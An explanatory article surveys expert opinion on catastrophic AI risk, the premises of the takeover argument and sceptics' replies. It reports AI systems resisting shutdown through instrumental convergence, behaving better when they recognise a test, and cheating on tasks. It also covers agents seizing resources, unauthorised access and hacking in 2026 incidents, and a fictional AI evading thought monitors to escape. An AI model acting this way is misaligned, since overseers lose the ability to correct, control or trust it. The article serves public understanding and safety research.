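# Expert opinion on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and how the press reports voices from outside academia

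## The claim, the speakers and four kinds of agreement

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think that systems far more capable than people could one day kill everyone or permanently take control of humanity's future. Other AI researchers think the danger is remote or imaginary, and complain that talk of it distracts from harm that AI already causes. Newspapers and broadcasters have brought the dispute to a wide public since about 2014. They quote physicists, philosophers, company heads and at least one self-taught theorist, as well as computer scientists. To understand what "the experts" believe, a reader therefore needs to know which belief is at issue and what makes somebody an expert on it.

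### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires less. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

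In the United States, the word "superintelligence" has acquired a second, looser meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some federal agencies still write "AI", Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The new usage includes ordinary chatbots, so an American headline about "super intelligence" from the autumn of 2026 may be about any AI product.

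Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In some of the feared outcomes, people survive but have no say in what happens next. Researchers often use the term "loss of control", which Bengio and colleagues apply to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They add that these scenarios vary in severity, and that the most severe include the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

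Catastrophic risk is broader and covers any harm on a very large scale, even if humanity survives. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. Studies set different thresholds for a catastrophe, so a figure for catastrophic risk is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used. The word "existential" can also cover different outcomes. Müller and Bostrom asked experts to divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which they labelled "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents who feared extinction and those who feared permanent rule by machines would have put their numbers in the same category.

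Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. It does not require malice or consciousness. Developers train a modern system on examples and rewards rather than writing out its goals line by line, and what it picks up may differ from what they had in mind. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, the reward itself was flawed. People gave feedback on the systems' answers, and the systems became more persuasive to those people without getting more answers right.

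Recursive self-improvement is AI designing better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. Müller and Bostrom call the accelerating growth that might follow an "intelligence explosion". AI already does part of the work of building AI, though the process is still some way from running without people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*).

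Finally there is p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

### A short chronology

The worry is about as old as computing; Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. It reached a mass readership in 2014. That May, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in *The Independent* against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The same year, Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, found about 200 articles on the subject in British newspapers between 2007 and June 2023. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public a one-sentence statement,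 signed by hundreds of executives and academics, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The loudest alarm came in September 2026. On the 8th, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and several people still at the company agreed with him. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry needed to slow its work, according to Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, wrote that fears of AI wiping out humanity were "surging". President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll from the same week in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity".

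### Four propositions

The sentence "experts agree that AI threatens humanity" can stand for at least four different propositions:

1. A catastrophe from advanced AI is possible.
2. The probability of that catastrophe is above some stated level, such as 5%.
3. The danger deserves priority over other problems with AI.
4. AI development should slow down because of it.

Possibility is the easiest of these to grant, though not everyone does. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extreme outcomes implausible because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which collects estimates from well-known figures, lists the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun at 0%.

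A claim about probability needs an event and a period as well as a number. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the attempt to prevent misalignment) at Anthropic, gave all three when he responded to Coxon's resignation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The number may change if the event or the period changes. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the p(doom) of Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, as about 50%. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for human extinction, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hinton may have changed his mind, but he could also hold both views at once, because p(doom) includes futures in which people survive without control.

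Giving priority to extinction risk means putting it ahead of AI's other harms, because money, laws and public attention directed at preventing extinction are not directed at fraud, biased decisions or lost jobs. The signatories of the 2023 statement placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not rank it against these other harms.

Calls to slow down also differ in strength. Amodei wanted companies to work more slowly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, went much further. Its open letter, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. People could sign the letter without giving any probability.

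Anyone who puts the probability above 5% must also think the event is possible, but people can otherwise hold almost any combination of these views. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still consider it a top priority, because a 1% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who puts it at 20% may see no use in slowing AI development.

Imagine a university researcher, Ana, who trains models to read medical scans. She thinks AI could escape human control, and she puts the chance that it wipes out humanity this century at 5%. She does not think this risk should take priority over other problems with AI, because nobody has shown her a reliable way to reduce it. She does know how to find and fix a model that misses tumours in one group of patients, and those patients are in the clinic now. She also does not want AI development to slow, because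 she expects a pause would hold back the careful laboratories and let less careful ones take the lead.

The claim that "experts agree" is meaningful only if it specifies what they agree on. Depending on the question, a pollster can count Ana among the scientists who see a serious chance of extinction or among those who oppose a pause. Two newspapers could then print opposite headlines about what experts think, each with Ana in the majority, without misreporting her views.

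Real people split the propositions in much the same way. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that, as of March 2025, Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had all mentioned estimates of roughly 10–25% in interviews and had kept building AI without let-up. Amodei later called for a slower pace, a change in his policy position that did not require a change in his estimate. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, combined the propositions the other way round. In a post reproduced by Zeteo, he wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction and called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

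Survey results can be misread in the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". This is not evidence that most of them expect a catastrophe or want a pause, because a person can think that even a one-in-a-thousand danger deserves some researchers' concern.

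### Who is speaking

Two questions sort most of the people whom journalists quote: whether they hold a university post, and whether they specialise in AI.

| | Specialises in AI | Does not specialise in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **University post** | Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist at the Université de Montréal | Stephen Hawking, physicist at Cambridge, who died in 2018 |
| **No university post** | Evan Hubinger, researcher at Anthropic | Elon Musk, entrepreneur |

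Bengio is the simplest case, a professor who helped create modern machine learning and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Hawking was at least as eminent, but in cosmology. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, so he knows the industry as an owner, though he is not an AI researcher. Hubinger has no university post but works on the disputed problem every day.

People outside academia can be experts on AI. Ranking these people by academic standing would put Hawking above Hubinger on a question about AI, which is an odd result. The categories "non-academic" and "non-expert" may once have overlapped enough for the difference not to matter much, but companies now build the most capable systems and do much of the leading research on them. The Center for AI Safety lists David Silver and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories of its 2023 statement as scientists behind AlphaGo and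 the GPT models, and both did that work at companies. Company staff can also see things that professors cannot. In September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, Nolan reported. An outside academic cannot examine such a model unless the company grants access.

Work on AI risk has spread beyond universities too. Of the 24 people in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 11 give a university as their affiliation. Another 12 give think tanks, non-profits, research firms or public bodies, and one gives "Independent". Some people work both inside and outside universities, as Hinton did for years at the University of Toronto and Google.

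It helps, then, to describe people by what they do. A machine learning researcher does or publishes research on systems that learn from data, regardless of employer. A safety specialist is a researcher whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Coxon fits the first description because he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model and the one that uses the most computation. Hubinger fits both. A non-academic commentator is anyone who speaks publicly on AI risk without a university post. That label covers both Hubinger and Musk, so a reader can learn very little from it about what either of them knows.

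Knowledge from outside AI can also matter if it bears on the point in dispute. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, about cases in which AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Dinaburg's expertise qualified him to say that these had generally been security incidents. He would not predict the future, and admitted that alignment looked much harder to work on than his own field.

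Eliezer Yudkowsky is hard to place in the table. He is self-taught, has no degree, and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that is not part of a university. Whether he counts as an AI specialist depends on how the field is defined. He does not build learning systems and is not known for publishing experiments on them, so few people would call him a machine learning researcher. But he has spent more than two decades on the question of whether anyone could make a superintelligent system safe, longer than almost all of the people now employed to work on it, and by that measure he is a safety specialist. With Nate Soares he wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *The Economics of p(doom)* puts his estimate of the risk at almost 100%. The range of expert opinion extends that high whether or not a journalist counts him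 as an expert, because the same paper gives the same figure for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

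## The case that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic

The argument for catastrophe starts from how developers train AI systems, which intermediate steps help with almost any goal, and how companies behave when rivals are close behind. Yudkowsky, Bengio and many others who fear a catastrophe hold some version of these five premises:

1. AI may come to exceed people at most intellectual tasks.
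2. Training does not reliably determine what an AI system pursues.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep operating and to gain resources.
4. People may be unable to correct a system that is more capable than they are.
5. Competition pushes developers to go ahead anyway.

If all five are true, people could build systems that take control from them and never give it back.

### The five premises

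The first premise holds only if machine ability keeps improving past the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the argument from Yudkowsky's institute, argues from history that once computers can do a task as well as people, they usually go on to do it much better. In the board game Go, programs went from losing to every professional to beating all of them within about a year.

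Go is a favourable example, though. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Nobody can score the running of a hospital that way. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, contrasts Waymo, which spent over a decade teaching its cars to drive before it opened a driverless taxi service to the public, with companies that release very able but not very dependable AI agents. He thinks this gap between ability and reliability protects people from an AI takeover for now, but he expects it to close, so his objection is about timing. Meanwhile, AI's abilities have spread far beyond games. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say will remain beyond AI for long.

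A very capable system would still be harmless if it pursued only what its makers intended, but developers have no direct way to make it do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) explains that training automatically adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and that nobody can edit those numbers by hand to give a system a particular goal. Developers mostly have to judge a system by its behaviour, which can mislead them, as it did with the agent that seemed to have learned to collect a coin but had learned to go to a particular place.

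Testing also has a limit, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can safely test a system only where it has no real chance of seizing control, but they need to know how it will behave when it has one. Similarly, a bank can watch a new cashier handle small sums for years, but it can't safely test whether he would steal the contents of the vault, because if he did, the money would be gone. An AI system may also recognise a test and behave better during it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, raised that possibility in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the model Claude Opus 4.6.

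The good behaviour of the models people use today is evidence against this. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned", although he remained very worried about later ones. Training has worked tolerably well so far and may continue to. Carlsmith's point still applies, however, because nearly all of that record comes from situations in which a model could not have taken over. He also describes how training might succeed. Developers would get a system to follow instructions where it can do little harm, and make sure that it is not faking. They would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they could predict it in dangerous ones, and give it instructions that rule out seizing control. He thinks all but the last of these steps pose deep challenges, and hopes that AI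 will speed up the research. The second premise therefore depends partly on whether superintelligence arrives before that research is done.

People who think an unintended goal learned in training would be dangerous usually point to instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, described the idea in 2008, and Bostrom later named it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot that has to fetch coffee. Even without any fear of death, the robot has to stay switched on to fetch the coffee. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for most goals.

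Many different goals could give an AI system a reason to avoid being shut down. Suppose a system can either shut down or keep running and bring about any one of nine other outcomes. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, shutdown ranks first 10% of the time, and the system has a reason to keep running the other 90%. With 99 other outcomes, that share rises to 99%.

Developers do not choose goals at random, however. They train systems to be useful, and a system that answers a question and stops has little use for money or continued operation. The reasoning applies to systems that plan over long periods to bring about some lasting change in the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes the danger seriously but argues that whether resources or continued operation are useful depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need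 not seek power. Defenders of the premise answer that companies are building the systems to which it applies, because customers will pay for an agent that can complete a long project without help. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have reason to let a person switch it off, because the attempt suggests that it was doing something wrong.

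Turning the machine off is also the common-sense answer to the fourth premise. It works if people notice the problem, agree about it and act in time. Sienicki and Sienicki express the worry as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the consequential ability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens when ability grows faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither quantity has an agreed measure. A widening gap also does not prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had spare capacity.

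To gain power, a superintelligent system would need equipment, money and people's cooperation as well as intelligence. But companies give AI access to computers and customers because that is where it is useful, and people then come to rely on it. People could lose control this way without the AI ever rebelling. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail will ever go against a program that labels the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already defer to simple programs in familiar cases, he reasons, people would find it hard to push back against a superhuman system on a subject they barely understood.

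The four premises so far support a loss of control much more directly than they support extinction, which needs a further argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live all over the world in very different conditions. Scher and colleagues suggest two ways extinction might happen, both of which are possible. A system might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something that leaves no room for them.

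The fifth premise addresses why the people building these systems carry on if they believe any of this. At a meeting on AI safety that Conitzer attended in October 2026, one suggestion was that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Other participants rejected the comparison. Whether it holds depends on how large the risk is, as an invented example shows. Two companies can each build a superintelligent system or hold back. A sole winner gains 10 points and a loser gets 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If both hold back, each gains 4 points from ordinary AI. A catastrophe is equally likely whether one company builds or both do, and each company loses 100 points if it happens.

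| Average result for one company | Catastrophe risk 3% | Catastrophe risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 4 | 4 |
| Only this company builds | 6.7 | −12 |
| Only the rival builds | −3 | −20 |
| Both build | 1.85 | −16 |

At a 3% risk, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building whether or not its rival builds, so both build and get 1.85, when they could have had 4 by not building. At 20%, building makes sense only for a company that expects its rival to build. Two companies that believed the risk was 20% and could check on each other would both stop. A race can therefore come from low estimates of the risk or from lack of trust, and these causes need different remedies.

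Real companies show some of both pressures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply by Amodei to a critic of the company, in which he calls his strategy a "race to the top". He argues that by building the technology responsibly, Anthropic can raise standards across the industry, and that it has far more influence at the frontier. He also lists decisions that cost the company money, including its support for state AI laws and strict safeguards against biological weapons. So competition limits restraint but does not rule it out. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's own calls to slow down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company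 would catch up in around six months.

### Near-certainty and a few per cent

People who accept these premises can still disagree widely about the risk. The probability that all five are true is the product of the probabilities of each, given that the ones before it are true. Someone who gives each premise 99% arrives at 95% for all five. At 80% each, the result is 33%, and at 55% each it is 5%. Yudkowsky has long objected to this sort of calculation because almost any conclusion can be made to look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. The calculation also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse, which would raise the total. But it does show that someone can find every premise more likely than not and still think catastrophe is improbable.

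Yudkowsky and Soares are at the top of the range. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", humanity will die out. They start from the claim that developers grow AI rather than design it. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that uses contraception and enjoys calorie-free sweeteners. Nobody would have predicted either from the selection process alone. They argue that a system trained to be helpful may similarly come to pursue something strange that merely went along with helpfulness during training, and that very few of the strange things it might pursue would allow people to survive.

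The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and eventually destroys humanity. Conitzer highlights how Sable's thoughts drift into what amounts to a different language, with different content, and so get past safeguards that look for bad thoughts. The AI's later actions are fairly mundane by comparison. The story is an illustration, and Yudkowsky and Soares base their confidence on a different claim, that humanity gets only one try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the book compares superintelligence with a space probe, which nobody can retrieve for repairs after launch.

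The comparison with evolution is open to challenge because developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, test their models constantly and retrain them when something goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that all this testing happens before a system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The disagreement is largely about how much people can learn about a stronger system from a weaker one. If the lessons carry over well, developers have many tries, and near-certainty of catastrophe is hard to justify.

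Given this forecast, the book argues for an international halt. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, have drafted an agreement that would prohibit training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that companies have already carried out.

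Bengio, Hinton and Russell accept much of the reasoning but not the near-certainty. Scher and colleagues quote Bengio as saying in 2023 that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", and Hinton has called 10% a reasonable figure for extinction. Russell emphasizes how little is known. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that Conitzer quotes, he observes that researchers are only beginning to understand what simple decision-making systems are pursuing, let alone machines that could design their own successors. On this moderate view, alignment may well be solvable, but nobody knows yet, and a failure could be permanent.

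A moderate estimate of catastrophic risk is compatible with AI systems that behave well most of the time. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) records an exchange among safety specialists on this point. Rohan Subramani, who started it, was about 90% confident that present systems behave roughly as developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he thought there was about an 80% chance that this would stay true up to early superintelligence. He still put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%, because of what might happen on the few remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed and thought that most of the danger came from systems with consistently unintended goals. If Cotton-Barratt is right, good average behaviour would be much more reassuring.

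### Is a 5% risk enough to act on?

The moderate case depends on expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction comes to 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Scher and colleagues compare this with other dangers, such as nuclear accidents, which governments impose strict rules to prevent even though they are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

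By this calculation the problem is large, but whether a particular policy is worthwhile also depends on how far it reduces the risk. If slowing AI down by a year delayed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, six million more people would die. To make up for those deaths, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by six million divided by eight billion, or 0.075 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the risk is 5% and a year of research can lower it. But the risk may not fall at all if the extra year only gives a less careful company time to catch up.

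A more basic objection is that the 5% has no foundation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down. No civilisation is known to have built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count, and equally well-informed people give figures that differ by a factor of fifty. Multiplying a guess by an enormous loss can also make nearly anything look urgent. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction still comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and an imaginative person could invent hundreds of such dangers.

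Defenders can fairly reply that they are not relying on a tiny probability or an invented danger, since many specialists put the risk at several per cent. To the objection that these estimates have no track record, they can say only that everybody is in the same position. A government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is acting as if the probability were close to zero, and it has no record to support that either. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the problem by declining to give a probability. They would have researchers gather evidence on each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss, which is slower and gives no headline figure but produces work that other people can check. The 5% estimate is good enough to justify that research, but it is a weak basis for choosing between a one-year delay and a ten-year ban.

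### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement would strengthen the case mainly by leaving people less time to respond. Suppose that people need twelve months to build the next generation of AI, and that each generation then halves the time needed to build the next. Five generations would take just over 23 months instead of five years. Safety research might keep pace if it also sped up, but laws and elections would not. Conitzer adds that people may have to leave the final safety work to the AI, because events would move too fast for them or the judgements would be too complex. The alignment they had achieved by then would have to be good enough.

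The process could also stall. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and new models need chips and electricity that software cannot supply. In a passage Conitzer quotes, two Anthropic authors point out that more intelligence cannot reveal in a weekend what a drug does over decades. Conitzer himself asked an AI system, in a single prompt with no real detail, to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. The model was poor, as he expected given how little computing power he had. The test shows that AI can now carry out many of the steps, but not that it can find the ideas that would make its successor better than itself.

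Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal company data that outsiders can rarely access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

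However, the catastrophe argument does not need a runaway process, because none of its five premises depends on who does the research or how long it takes. If people built a superintelligent system by ordinary methods over thirty years and still did not know how to control what it pursued, they would face the same problem, though they would have had longer to work on it.

### What AI systems did in 2026

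Until recently, most of the evidence for the second and third premises came from theory and laboratory experiments. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe groups of agents that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. The three writers are campaigners and chose their examples to support a thesis. Still, one would expect such behaviour from instrumental convergence.

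Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In a letter to Congress, which Mowshowitz mentions and which the company later walked back, Anthropic attributed the incidents to that error and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. The error matters a great deal, since a model that attacks what its instructions describe as a practice target is doing roughly what the testers asked. But the incidents also show that people can lose track of what a system is connected to, and the fourth premise requires only that as a starting point.

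It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which internet access seemed possible and found three of these four cases, or one in 47,000. It eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four cases of that severity, or one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from settings where a model had little opportunity to do anything similar. Neither rate is strong evidence of how often a more capable system with more freedom would behave this way.

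METR tried to assess the danger more directly in a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to an automated digest, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations outside their developers' control, but could not have made those operations very hard to shut down.

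In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions.

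METR's best guess in that review counts against the claim that the AI of mid-2026 was about to destroy humanity. But limited ability is a safeguard that developers are working hard to remove, and the reviewers had much less confidence in the safeguards that would be left. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but this time added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

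## The case that the danger is overstated or misplaced

Few sceptics reject every step of the argument for catastrophe. Yann LeCun doubts that today's methods lead to superintelligence and thinks engineers can keep whatever comes next under control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to become very capable but deny that capability by itself gives a machine power over people. They also object to putting a probability on extinction, an objection that someone very worried about AI could share. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender object mainly that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Because these objections differ, evidence against one often has no bearing on the others.

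### Can present methods get there?

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

LeCun thinks that language models will not understand the physical world well enough to act in it, because they learn from text and nobody writes down most of what a toddler knows about objects. He told reporters in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI needs a completely new kind of system, one that takes in its surroundings and predicts the next action as people do, according to Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly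 appear.

LeCun sketched such a system in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It uses an internal model of the world to predict the results of several possible courses of action, scores those results, and takes the action with the best score. Designers write part of the scoring rule by hand, and training cannot change that part. If the fixed part gives a very bad score to anything that injures a person, the system should avoid such actions however well they would serve its task.

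Designers cannot write "injures a person" directly into a machine. Any rule against it has to rely on the system's learned picture of the world, which may be wrong or may miss an injury that happens slowly or far away. LeCun would leave such problems to ordinary engineering. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. But aircraft became safe partly because investigators could study crashes, and that approach does not help if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, humanity gets only one try.

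The technical objection has been a poor guide to what AI will be unable to do. In a 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering that question correctly. In Seoul, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception because writing software is a big part of building AI.

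His broader claim, that making current systems larger will not produce general intelligence, is harder to test. Most AI researchers who answered a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence agreed with it. Even if it is true, it means only that someone has to find a missing idea, and LeCun has founded a company to look for it. His objection therefore supports the view that superintelligence will arrive later more than the view that it will never arrive.

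Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, goes further and calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) asked him why Hinton was so worried. Jordan replied that Hinton thinks people have worked out how the brain works, can rebuild it in silicon, and could copy it endlessly and pool what the copies learn. In Jordan's view, "none of the steps in this argument is credible". That seems too strong for the copying step, since companies already run many copies of the same model at once. The general case for catastrophe also does not require AI to work like a brain.

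### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, offers a view that does not depend on AI staying weak. Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They use it to describe today's AI, to predict AI's foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They call the future they describe their median outcome but do not give it a probability.

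*AI as Normal Technology* starts from the observation that a new ability does good or harm only when people use it, and use comes at the end of a series of stages. A model that could plan a hospital's staffing has no effect until a company turns it into a product, managers learn to rely on it, and the hospital changes its rules to let them. The table gives the four stages with examples from Narayanan's slides of the same title.

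| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | An AI code editor | The gap between an able model and a useful product |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | The time people need to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations and laws |

Because each stage has its own speed limit, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

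On the risk of an AI takeover, Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" conflates two things, "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A chess program can beat every human player and still have no power, because nobody has given it any. They argue that people and organisations would keep control of advanced AI, and that controlling it would become a growing part of people's work. They think this is possible without solving alignment, because an organisation can restrict a system's access, monitor it and cut it off automatically, much as a bank guards against dishonest staff without first making them honest. In the guide, they write that this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

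Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AI is a normal technology, governments should build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than restrict development. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse by concentrating control over AI.

The guide gives two examples of slow adoption. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. In a survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and the ChatGPT figure partly undercuts the argument. The guide mentions that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so one product change ended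 what had looked like a slow human habit. Hospitals and courts will not change that easily, and a historian's talk published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) still found in November 2026 that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

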